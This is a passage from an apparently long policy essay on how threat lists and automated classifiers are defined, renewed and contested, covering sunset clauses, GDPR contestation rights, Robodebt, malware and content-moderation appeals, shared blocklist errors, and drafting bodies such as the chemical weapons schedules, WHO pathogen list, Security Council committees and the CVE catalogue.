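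In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams argued that expiry dates were a weak safeguard unless a proper review informed the decision to renew. A legislature that learns nothing new before the deadline has little reason to change its vote. Hall has warned that exceptional measures can spread to ordinary crime and become "irreversibly embedded". If other laws copy a temporary power, it may remain in those laws after the original expires.

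### Making renewal harder

If renewal is routine, an expiry date produces paperwork and makes an old entry look newly approved. The evidence above suggests that this happens most when the designator can renew its own decision with little effort and nobody has to argue against it. The commission proposed two changes to how Parliament first approves bans, which could also apply to renewals. Each organisation would have a separate order, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would see any secret evidence in advance. Three other designs make renewal itself more demanding.

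The simplest rule for renewal is to require evidence of something that happened or came to light since the last renewal. This rule makes an effective ban hard to renew, because a group that cannot operate leaves few traces. Evidence that the group is still recruiting, raising money or keeping weapons should therefore count, even without an attack. If no such evidence appears for several years, the listing should lapse, provided the designator can restore it quickly. President Obama ended a national emergency over Burma in 2016, together with the sanctions under it, and President Biden declared a new one within two weeks of the military coup of February 2021.

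In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed requiring increasingly large majorities to extend emergency powers. A president could use the powers alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months, but the next two months would need 60 percent, the next 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which every extension after the first needs 60 percent.

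Under Ackerman's rule, a minority of just over a fifth could end a power that was still needed. Threat lists may more often have the opposite problem of keeping entries that are no longer needed, since few legislators want to vote for a group that ministers call terrorist. The House of Commons approved the order that banned Palestine Action by 385 votes to 26, or 94 percent of the votes cast, which would have met even an 80 percent threshold. Those 385 votes were only 59 percent of all 650 members, so a rule that counted absent members would have had more effect. A requirement for rising majorities suits broad emergency powers and criteria better than individual entries, because a legislature cannot give close attention to 98 groups every two months.

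The third design caps the number of renewals. In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with one-year restrictions that ministers could extend only once. To restrict the same person again after that, ministers needed evidence of new terrorism-related activity, so the law combined a cap with a fresh-evidence rule. A decade later ministers asked Parliament to let them renew the restrictions indefinitely, but after opposition in the House of Lords they accepted a five-year limit.

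## Contestability built into automated decisions and shared blocklists

Renewal votes and regular reviews suit lists short enough for people to read. A malware scanner or content filter may classify millions of items a day, usually without any official looking at the results. Nobody can hold a hearing on each item, so people can challenge these systems only if the designers have provided a way.

### From a right to a design

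Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

Marco Almada, a legal scholar, described the limits of this right in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). It was unclear whether the right covered decisions that a person formally makes but software shapes. People might also lack the information to use it, and a human reviewer could introduce new biases. Almada concluded that developers must provide for challenges at every stage of a system's life, an approach called contestability by design.

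In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly settled how far the right extends. It held that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if lenders draw strongly on that score. The supplier of a shared verdict therefore cannot always leave its customers to handle complaints.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for an American right to contest automated decisions. They compared ways of contesting decisions by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or substantive rights too. Article 22 of the GDPR is a broad standard that doesn't specify the form of the review. Under American credit card law, which is far more precise, a customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates,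 and the company must finish within 90 days.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turns the research on contestability into a framework for designers. The table applies the framework's five features to a malware filter.

| Feature | Who builds or uses it | What it could mean for a malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers | A second scanner checks each block, and a person examines disagreements |
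| Interactive control | Operators, and sometimes the people affected | A user can release a file from quarantine |
| Explanations | Mainly the people affected | A software maker learns which behaviour led to the block |
| Requests for human review | The people affected and groups acting for them | An analyst with power to change the verdict re-examines the program |
| Tools for scrutiny | The people affected and outside bodies | The company publishes its criteria and error rates |

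The framework also has six practices, most of which belong to a particular stage. When developers decide what to build, they assess the likely harm and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished system. While they design it and collect training data, they let affected people argue about how the system should represent them. While building and testing it, they look for bias and gather feedback. After release, they monitor results and use appeals to improve the system. Training for users and oversight by outside bodies continue throughout.

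Developers largely settle the criterion when they choose the system's purpose, categories and data, before it makes any decisions. An appeal form added after release can correct entries, but it affects the criterion only if someone uses the appeals to revise it.

Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that people can really contest a decision. Alfrink and colleagues draw on the legal theorist Claudio Sarra, who holds that contesting a decision means exchanging arguments about its substance. To do that, people need to know why the decision is justified as well as how the system reached it. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, also calls for organisations to explain why they built and deployed the system. Without that explanation, people would struggle to dispute anything beyond a single result.

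The framework is based on a small set of papers, and many of the designs in them had not been tested in practice. Alfrink and colleagues did not expect the framework to fit weapons or decisions that leave little time for a person to intervene. A malware filter has to act in a fraction of a second, so its users mostly need a quick way to undo a block.

### Putting a number on contestability

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a contestability score from 0 to 1. An organisation rates its own system on eight properties, divides each rating by the maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The paper's main example is a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays.

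| Property | Weight | X-ray system | After harder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
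| Total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.927 |

Clinicians can challenge the X-ray system, but patients have no formal appeal process, and nobody tells them they have a right to appeal. The system still scores 0.551. Easier changes, such as informing patients and creating an appeal process, raise the score only to 0.622. Harder changes include outside audits and complaint channels in several languages.

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. A more serious problem is that the score adds up properties that depend on one another. A system that nobody could challenge would get zero for openness and ease, but would still score 0.81 overall if it got full marks on everything else. Multiplying the ratings would be more realistic, because a challenge fails if any one step is missing, and would give that system a score of zero.

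### Disputing one result or the categories behind it

Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, who appealed and got his name back. Many others appealed too, but the automated system stayed the same until the community took the issue to the press. Each appeal challenged a single decision, although the fault lay in the system's criteria for a real name.

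The study also included nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed: artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. They mainly proposed representation for people like themselves, better communication and more compassion.

In an earlier large online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against content moderation decisions. None of them made the process seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. Ordinary appeals may disappoint people because an appeal limited to whether one post broke the rules cannot address most of these complaints.

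*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes an experiment with 267 people on a fictional loan application. The chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. However, a later study in the same dissertation found that human involvement did improve perceptions of fairness.

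Users' sense that they were treated fairly is weak evidence that they can successfully challenge a decision. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that settings for controlling a news feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked what people would need to challenge an algorithmic decision. Their case was a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not yet deployed, to rank reports of illegal holiday lets. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional warning letter that mentioned a penalty of up to 21,750 euros, and then a sheet about the system.

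All 21 participants mainly wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed the factors that had raised their risk, such as "street code +3.87", but they could not tell from it what they had done wrong or how to put it right. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the property and had to prove it. Even then, they thought challenging it was more feasible for a group than for one person. Participants agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

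The sample was small and the penalty was hypothetical, but the answers fit what happened at Facebook. People first try to clear their own names, and most have no reason to continue once they succeed. Someone else has to notice that many successful appeals concern the same category. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publicising individual cases so that people can compare their treatment and act together.

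### What successful appeals reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints about their moderation decisions and lets users take unresolved disputes to certified outside bodies. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated a reversal rate of 39.1 percent, counting partial reversals, for the 45.3 million complaints that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025.

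Outside reviewers reverse even more, overturning the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. The centre overturned about three quarters of the decisions when it could review the content.

People with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, as with petitions to the UN Ombudsperson. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), also notes this bias. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5 percent of the removals are wrong. If 20 percent of the wrongly affected users appeal, and 1 percent of the others do, the platform receives 19,500 appeals. Perfect reviewers would reverse 51 percent of them, although only 5 percent of all removals were wrong. Another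 40,000 wrongly removed posts would stay down because nobody appealed.

Easier appeals would catch more of those mistakes. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are) describes the barriers that activists, sex educators and others faced when they used automated appeals to recover content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok. On 30 November 2026, the Commission gave Meta four months to simplify how users challenge its decisions and report illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reporting will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, which should help people who think a platform has wrongly left content up.

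All eleven outside bodies are free for users, and the platform pays the fees whatever the result. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, warn that these fees now reward deciding more cases over deciding them well. Bodies that earn more by deciding more disputes have little reason to spend days finding out why one category keeps failing.

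The outside bodies have little power over the categories. Their decisions do not bind the platforms, and 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, which the companies can change.

### Robodebt

An automated system can do the most damage when people have to disprove its findings. From 2016, Australia's welfare department used tax records to look for benefit overpayments. The scheme, widely known as Robodebt, often divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

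Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000. The department asked people to correct the figures with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. Officials had previously done more of this checking themselves.

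Some people won their appeals, but the department went on averaging. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were private, so other people could not rely on them.

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department reduced it to zero before the court could rule. In Deanna Amato's case, the court declared her debt unlawful, with the government's consent. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

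The American rule for disputed credit card charges would have limited the harm by letting people withhold payment while officials investigated. Publishing the tribunal's decisions would have done more to make the criterion easier to challenge, because everyone with a debt calculated by averaging could have used the same argument.

### Security software and its rivals

Security companies decide which programs count as threats, and the makers of those programs may be their competitors. A 1996 American statute gives security companies considerable protection from lawsuits when they supply filtering tools that help users block material the company or the user considers "otherwise objectionable".

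Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed software that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's security software blocked it as adware, and Zango sued. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the statute protected Kaspersky. One judge agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse this protection to block competitors, or anyone else "at its malicious whim".

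That warning became relevant in 2016, when the security company Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and began flagging products from a competitor, Enigma Software. Enigma claimed the change was an attack on a rival. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same appeals court held that the statute does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons.

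The case returned to the court in 2023, over whether the labels could count as false advertising. The judges held that "malicious" and "threat" are factual claims that evidence can disprove, at least when one security company applies them to another's product, but they treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion. The ruling let Enigma continue much of its lawsuit, although the court had not decided whether Enigma's products were harmless.

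The distinction between "threat" and "unwanted" protects software makers from the most damaging labels, but it also encourages security companies to be vague. A company that calls a program a threat may have to defend that claim in court, while calling the same program "unwanted" carries much less risk. Users may delete the program under either label.

### How errors spread and how corrections catch up

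Security companies also learn from one another's lists. In 2010 Kaspersky described an experiment in which it created 20 harmless files, labelled ten of them malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' scanners. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies had flagged the ten mislabelled files. Anyone who looked up one of those files could have seen more than a dozen apparent confirmations of a single false entry.

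A correction can reach everyone quickly if they all rely on one central list. On 31 January 2009, someone at Google mistakenly added "/" to the company's list of harmful websites. Because that character appears in every web address, Google's search engine warned that every result might harm the user's computer. Google corrected the list, and the problem lasted about 40 minutes for any one user.

In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software identified a core Windows file as a virus. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but many of the affected computers kept restarting or lost their network connections, so they could not download the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand.

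The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, supplies internet providers with a list of web pages that contain child sexual abuse images. In December 2008 it added a Wikipedia article about a 1976 album by the band Scorpions because of the album's cover. Several large providers blocked the page, and some showed their customers a false "not found" message. These providers also began sending visits to Wikipedia through a few shared addresses, so Wikipedia could no longer tell their customers apart, and its measures against vandalism stopped many of them from editing any article.

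Wikipedia's operators objected, and the IWF removed the entry from its blocklist after four days. Providers regularly loaded new versions of the list, so the removal reached them the same way the block had. The IWF took account of the image's age and wide availability, but it still considered the image potentially illegal and did not change its criterion for blocking.

Shared databases of file fingerprints make errors harder to trace. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced one for terrorist images and videos, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism now runs. The fingerprints, called hashes, are short codes computed from each file. Companies exchange them and decide for themselves what to do when a user's upload matches one. The database at first focused on groups on the UN sanctions lists, so a UN listing could lead several platforms to remove a video. The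 forum later widened the criteria to include material such as attackers' manifestos.

Member companies can dispute a fingerprint, but the person who uploaded the video can usually appeal only to the platform that removed it. That person may never learn that another company supplied the fingerprint. Even if the appeal succeeds, the fingerprint may stay in the database and keep matching other people's copies.

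Something similar happened at Facebook, whose owner, Meta, had added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited images. Meta's software then removed matching posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98 percent of them had won. Meta still kept the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image if users often win appeals against the removals it causes.

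These cases suggest several rules for shared lists:

1. **Record the source.** Each copy should show who made the original entry, when and why. Recipients should not count copies of one judgement as independent evidence.
2. **Send removals by the same route as additions.** The list's operator should also check that recipients have applied them, and provide another route in case an error disables the first.
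3. **Make copies expire.** If recipients must refresh each entry daily, a mistaken one disappears within about a day of its removal at the source.
4. **Connect appeals to the entry.** After a few successful appeals, the operator should suspend a fingerprint until someone has reviewed it.
5. **Test entries before release.** A scanner should never block a core system file that its maker could have checked in advance.

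Some of these rules have drawbacks. If copies expire daily, an attacker who takes the central list offline for two days could remove everyone's protection. Recipients could guard against this by keeping the last version during an outage while still applying any removals that reach them. Suspending entries after successful appeals also gives attackers a reason to submit false appeals, so only appeals that a reviewer has checked should count.

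### Explaining a rule without helping attackers

Security companies have a good reason to keep some of their methods secret. If a scanner blocks any program that contacts more than 50 computers a minute, malware authors who learn the limit can set their malware to contact 49. An explanation that helps an honest developer fix a mistake could also help a criminal avoid detection.

Secrecy offers less protection than it seems, because attackers can often test their programs against a scanner until one gets through. An honest developer may not learn that their program is blocked until customers complain. A company should therefore consider how much an explanation would add to what attackers can already find out.

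The risk also depends on what the rule measures. If a rule flags programs that install themselves without permission, a developer who learns this and starts asking permission has removed the harm. If a scanner looks for a compression tool that malware developers favour, they can switch tools and their malware will be just as dangerous. Companies can safely publish most criteria that describe harmful behaviour, while keeping secret the indirect signs they use to detect it.

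Companies can also give reasons without revealing thresholds. A company could tell a developer that their installer changes browser settings without consent, but omit the score that triggered the block. The developer could then correct the program or dispute the facts, though this will not help someone who thinks the threshold is unreasonable.

A trusted reviewer can examine what a company keeps secret. Alfrink and colleagues propose outside bodies that inspect whole systems as well as individual decisions. EU law already has a version of this review for personal data. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied. If the agency claimed that this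 would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much to disclose.

This kind of reviewer has some of a special advocate's weaknesses, but one with access to the whole system can compare thousands of decisions and may find a faulty category that no single appeal would reveal. Alfrink and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a system meets a stated condition without revealing confidential details. Such a proof could show that a company applied the same secret rule to everyone, but not that the rule was a good one.

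Attackers can also flood the appeal process. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a remedy on r/pics, a large picture-sharing community on Reddit. In a randomised experiment, some banned users went through Reddit's normal appeal process, while others had to provide more information before a volunteer moderator saw their appeal. Many in the second group gave up, so moderators saw only about 30 percent of its appeals. They still granted roughly as many as in the normal process.

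This suggests that a few questions can discourage many hopeless appeals without blocking many good ones. But a ban from a picture forum is minor, and someone who has lost an income or an account may find even a short form difficult. Extra questions make more sense for a software company disputing a malware label than for someone who must prove that a government debt does not exist.

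## Plural and rotating drafting bodies

Appeals, petitions and expiry dates apply to an existing threat definition. Changing who writes the definition may make it better or easier to revise. There are four main designs, and institutions often combine them.

| Design | What it should prevent | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with diverse members | The blind spots of one profession or country | Slow agreement | The World Health Organization's priority pathogens |
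| Rotating membership | Members defending their own past decisions | Lost expertise and memory | Elected members of the UN Security Council |
| Separate bodies for drafting and approval | Drafters judging their own work | More veto points | The chemical weapons schedules |
| Competing lists | Dependence on a single list | Inconsistent enforcement | Catalogues of software flaws |

### What nine votes add to one

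The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for larger panels in 1785. Suppose a panel votes on whether an organisation meets a criterion, and each member independently has a 70 percent chance of being right. The majority vote of a three-member panel is right 78 percent of the time, that of a nine-member panel about 90 percent, and that of a 25-member panel about 98 percent. A nine-member panel reaches the wrong answer only if at least five members are wrong.

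This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, reverses if members are more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of nine members is right 27 percent of the time, so a single member would do better. Panels that see only misleading intelligence could be in this position.

The theorem also requires members to judge independently, and people who work on security often don't. The table shows what happens with nine members who would each be right 70 percent of the time alone.

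| How the nine members vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 90% |
| In three groups of three, because each group shares the same training | 78% |
| From one shared source in half of all cases, and independently in the rest | 80% |
| From one shared source in every case | 70% |
| Three always vote to list, and the organisation is a real threat | 99% |
| Three always vote to list, and the organisation is harmless | 42% |

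The last two rows show the effect of political pressure. When three members are afraid to vote against a listing, the panel catches slightly more real threats but also lists most of the harmless organisations that come before it. A panel drawn from many countries can still have this problem if its members all read the same reports or fear the same ministers.

The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a group keeps weapons, but whether damage to property should count as terrorism is partly a question of values. The better reason to include a range of people in drafting a criterion is that some of them will notice whom it would hurt.

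Panels can also contradict themselves. Suppose five members apply the three-part American test for foreign terrorist organisations, and each part passes by four votes to one, with a different member dissenting each time. The panel lists the group if it votes on each part separately, but clears it if it votes once on the whole test, because three of the five members think one part fails. Philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox. A panel should choose its voting method before it knows which one favours the listing.

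### Why a larger panel can make amendments harder

Suppose new evidence later shows that the definition is wrong, and each of the nine members again has a 70 percent chance of judging a proposed amendment correctly. Their chance of fixing the definition depends heavily on how many of them must agree to amend it.

| Votes needed | Chance that a good amendment passes | Chance that a bad amendment passes |
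|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 90% | 10% |
| Six of nine | 73% | 2.5% |
| All nine | 4% | 0.002% |

Adding members makes good amendments more likely to pass under majority voting but less likely under unanimity, where the chance falls to about one in 7,500 with 25 members. A diverse body that works by consensus may therefore avoid a bad first definition but be unable to correct the mistakes it does make.

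Drafters who need consensus can also settle on a phrase that each side reads differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets governments use some toxic chemicals for "law enforcement" but does not define the term. In *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, the CWC Coalition (2019), a network of campaign groups, notes that such ambiguities are "not there by accident", because negotiators needed them in order to agree on the whole text. Member states argued for years over whether the phrase covered spraying people with chemicals that act on the brain. In 2021 they decided by vote that it did not, which changed how governments should read the phrase without amending the treaty.

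### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people, whether or not it is on one of the Convention's three schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection, so leaving a chemical off them weakens monitoring but does not make it legal to use as a weapon.

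Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a single member state can block an amendment to the treaty itself by voting against it. Even if nobody does, every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The schedules have an easier procedure:

1. Any member state can propose a change. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, has 60 days to assess the consequences.
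2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days.
3. The recommendation takes effect unless a member state objects within another 90 days.
4. If one objects, all the members decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after the OPCW announces it, and nobody has to ratify it.

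Silence counts as agreement, much as it does under the reversed vote, and a single objector can delay a change but not block it. The procedure covers the whole annex containing the schedules, including the guidelines for what belongs on them. States can therefore change the criterion for listing a chemical as easily as they can change an entry, which few other threat definitions allow.

Nobody changed the schedules for 22 years. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which the schedules did not include. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition that October, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the Executive Council recommended it on 14 January 2019.

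Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed a longer list of additions. CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that many governments accepted most of it but doubted that one group of chemicals met the criteria. The Executive Council did not adopt Russia's proposal. On 9 April, days before the Western proposal would have passed if no state had objected, Russia objected to it, and Burundi objected to the Council's decision on Russia's proposal. Russia then revised the disputed part, and in November the full conference adopted both proposals by consensus within seconds.

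Russia's objection delayed the Western proposal by about seven months, but the members ended up with a wider set of additions that no government opposed. Russia might have had less reason to accept the outcome if drafting had been limited to the OPCW's staff or a Western committee.

But an easy procedure does not ensure that anyone will use it. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed the Novichok programme in the 1990s, but no state secured a change until after the attack. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board could raise such gaps, but it gives advice on request and has no power under Article XV to propose changes. If the board could force the Executive Council to consider a proposal, there would be no need to wait for a government to act.

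### A larger panel for the pathogen list

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of priority pathogens to guide research on vaccines and treatments. The 2018 version had eight entries. Most were single diseases or small groups of related ones, and one was "Disease X", a placeholder for a then-unknown disease. WHO called the 2018 exercise an annual review, but the next full revision came in 2024.

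The revision began in November 2022. WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) reports that more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens from 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. Each family had its own expert group. According to the meeting agenda, WHO's *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024), each group first decided whether its family contained anything that could cause an international emergency, then proposed representative pathogens for researchers to study. An advisory committee reviewed the results for all families together.

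The revision changed the criterion as well as the entries, because WHO now prioritizes whole families of pathogens and not just individual diseases. Research on one member of a family may help against an undiscovered relative. Malik Peiris, a virologist who worked on the coronavirus group, pointed out in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* that no human vaccine existed for any coronavirus before Covid-19. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, also supports the new approach.

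WHO could make this change fairly easily because its list directs research and does not ban anything. WHO did not need approval from a legislature or a treaty conference, and no police force or bank had built its procedures around the old entries. The revision's success is therefore limited evidence that a large panel could rewrite a criterion for terrorism.

It is also unclear how much the number of scientists improved the result. The expert groups all used the same method, so they could have shared its faults, although the WHO report took their consistent findings as support for it. The report also acknowledged gaps in the evidence on how pathogens spread and how severe they are. The chairs of the expert groups also led the discussions of the committee that reviewed their work, so drafting and approval were not fully separate. WHO could test the method better by asking two groups to assess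 the same family without seeing each other's conclusions.

### Rotation on the Security Council

An official who didn't approve an entry has less to lose by admitting that it was wrong. This is the best argument for rotation, and the UN Security Council seems well placed to benefit from it. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms, and five of them leave each year. Two years after a listing, the terms of all the elected members who agreed to it have ended.

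The five permanent members of the Security Council never rotate off, however, and they keep their files. Rotation therefore brings in new critics of an old entry, but permanent members that may have approved it can still block its removal through the ordinary process.

Rotation also means that members must regularly fill vacant posts. Elected members usually chair the sanctions committees and manage requests to add or remove names. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), members try to agree on these posts by 1 October for the following year but have never met that deadline. They treat all the posts as one package, so a dispute about one committee can leave every committee without a chair. Elected members also compete harder for the posts than they used to, because many now see them as a way to advance their own priorities, according to Security Council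 Report's *May 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

The UN Security Council did not name the 2025 chairs of its subsidiary bodies until 29 May, and their terms ended that December (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2025). The delay was longer the next year. The United States opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti, and Colombia gave way. Russia and China then rejected any package of appointments that included the committee on Iran, because they did not accept that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force. On 19 August 2026 the Council's elected and incoming members called this the longest delay in its history (Latvia's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members*, 2026). A month later, Russia and China also ended the mandate for independent monitoring of the Iran sanctions (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate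 for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

The Council's president stands in when committees have no chairs, but the presidency changes every month, so eight countries had filled in by August. They handled urgent business, such as new listing requests, but committees missed briefings from UN agencies and their own experts. Some members thought running the committees normally would reduce the pressure to reach a deal. China, as president in May, chose not to circulate a report on the Iran committee, so Colombia circulated it in June.

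A chair who stays for a year or two, unlike a one-month caretaker, can visit the country concerned and learn which armed groups still matter. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board loses less knowledge through rotation. Its 25 experts serve for up to two consecutive three-year terms, according to OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*. If everyone stayed for the full six years and departures were evenly spread, about four would leave each year, and the average member would have three years' experience, compared with one year for the average elected member of the Security Council on the same assumptions.

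Longer terms preserve expertise but give members more past decisions to defend. Written reasons for each entry help with both problems, because newcomers can learn why the body added it and check whether those reasons still apply. Without such records, a rotating body has to rely on the memory of its permanent staff or members, which gives them the most influence over its account of past decisions.

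Security Council Report describes several ways to fill the posts on time. Members could negotiate only over the posts of departing countries, or a vice-chair who is staying on the Council could take over until they agree. They could also assign posts by alphabetical order, regional rotation or a random draw, though a country might then have little interest in its committee or little capacity to run it. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) adds the option of confirming the agreed chairs while talks continue on the rest. Having a vice-chair take over automatically looks best for threat lists, because it keeps someone who knows the cases and makes a deadlock less useful as a bargaining tool.

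### The vulnerability catalogue and its rivals

Computer security teams identify software flaws by their numbers in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, an American non-profit, launched it in 1999 and runs it with US government funding. By 2025 more than 450 organisations in about 40 countries could add entries. Most of these "numbering authorities" are software companies. Others include research groups and government response teams.

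Numbering authorities all define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, but they apply this definition differently. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, became a numbering authority in February 2024. They reason that almost any kernel bug might affect security, so they have numbered thousands of fixes, including many that other developers would treat as routine. A company that sells software has an incentive to number fewer, since each new entry makes a fault in its product public.

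Anyone who disagrees with an entry can complain to the authority that issued it, and then to the organisation that supervises that authority. The catalogue can mark the entry as disputed in the meantime. If the challenge succeeds, its number stays in the catalogue with a "rejected" label, so that anyone who finds it in an old report can see what happened.

In 2023 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, found that a US government database had rated the severity of an old curl bug 9.8 out of 10. He considered the bug harmless and asked MITRE to reject the entry for it. MITRE only marked the entry as disputed, and the government database cut the rating to 3.3. In January 2024 the curl project became a numbering authority itself, which gave it much more control over future entries about its own software but also a conflict of interest in judging them.

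The hundreds of authorities that number entries in the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities still depended on one source of money. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract with the US government was about to expire, and the government extended it only at the last moment. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to make the catalogue independent. A Luxembourg response centre launched a rival system in which participating organisations issue numbers without a central authority's approval. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already building a database under a 2022 law and opened it in May.

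Rival catalogues let people switch if one collapses or its maintainers refuse to correct it, but the same flaw may have different numbers and severity ratings in different catalogues. Cross-references reduce the confusion.

How well competing lists work depends on how enforcers combine them. Suppose three lists each wrongly include 10 percent of harmless items and miss 10 percent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

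| When the enforcer blocks an item | Harmless items blocked | Dangerous items missed |
|---|---|---|
| It is on one chosen list | 10% | 10% |
| It is on any of the three | 27% | 0.1% |
| It is on at least two | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two lists to agree reduces both kinds of mistake. But a bank that fears a fine will probably block anyone on any list, and competition between the lists then harms people listed by mistake. If the lists copy one another, as antivirus companies did with Kaspersky's mislabelled files, agreement between two of them may be very weak evidence.

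Competing lists work for software filters and research priorities, where each user can choose which list to trust, but not for criminal law, because people need to know which groups it is a crime to join. Governments can still compare their lists with those of other countries and ask why they differ, without making anyone obey several at once.

### Drafting by lot

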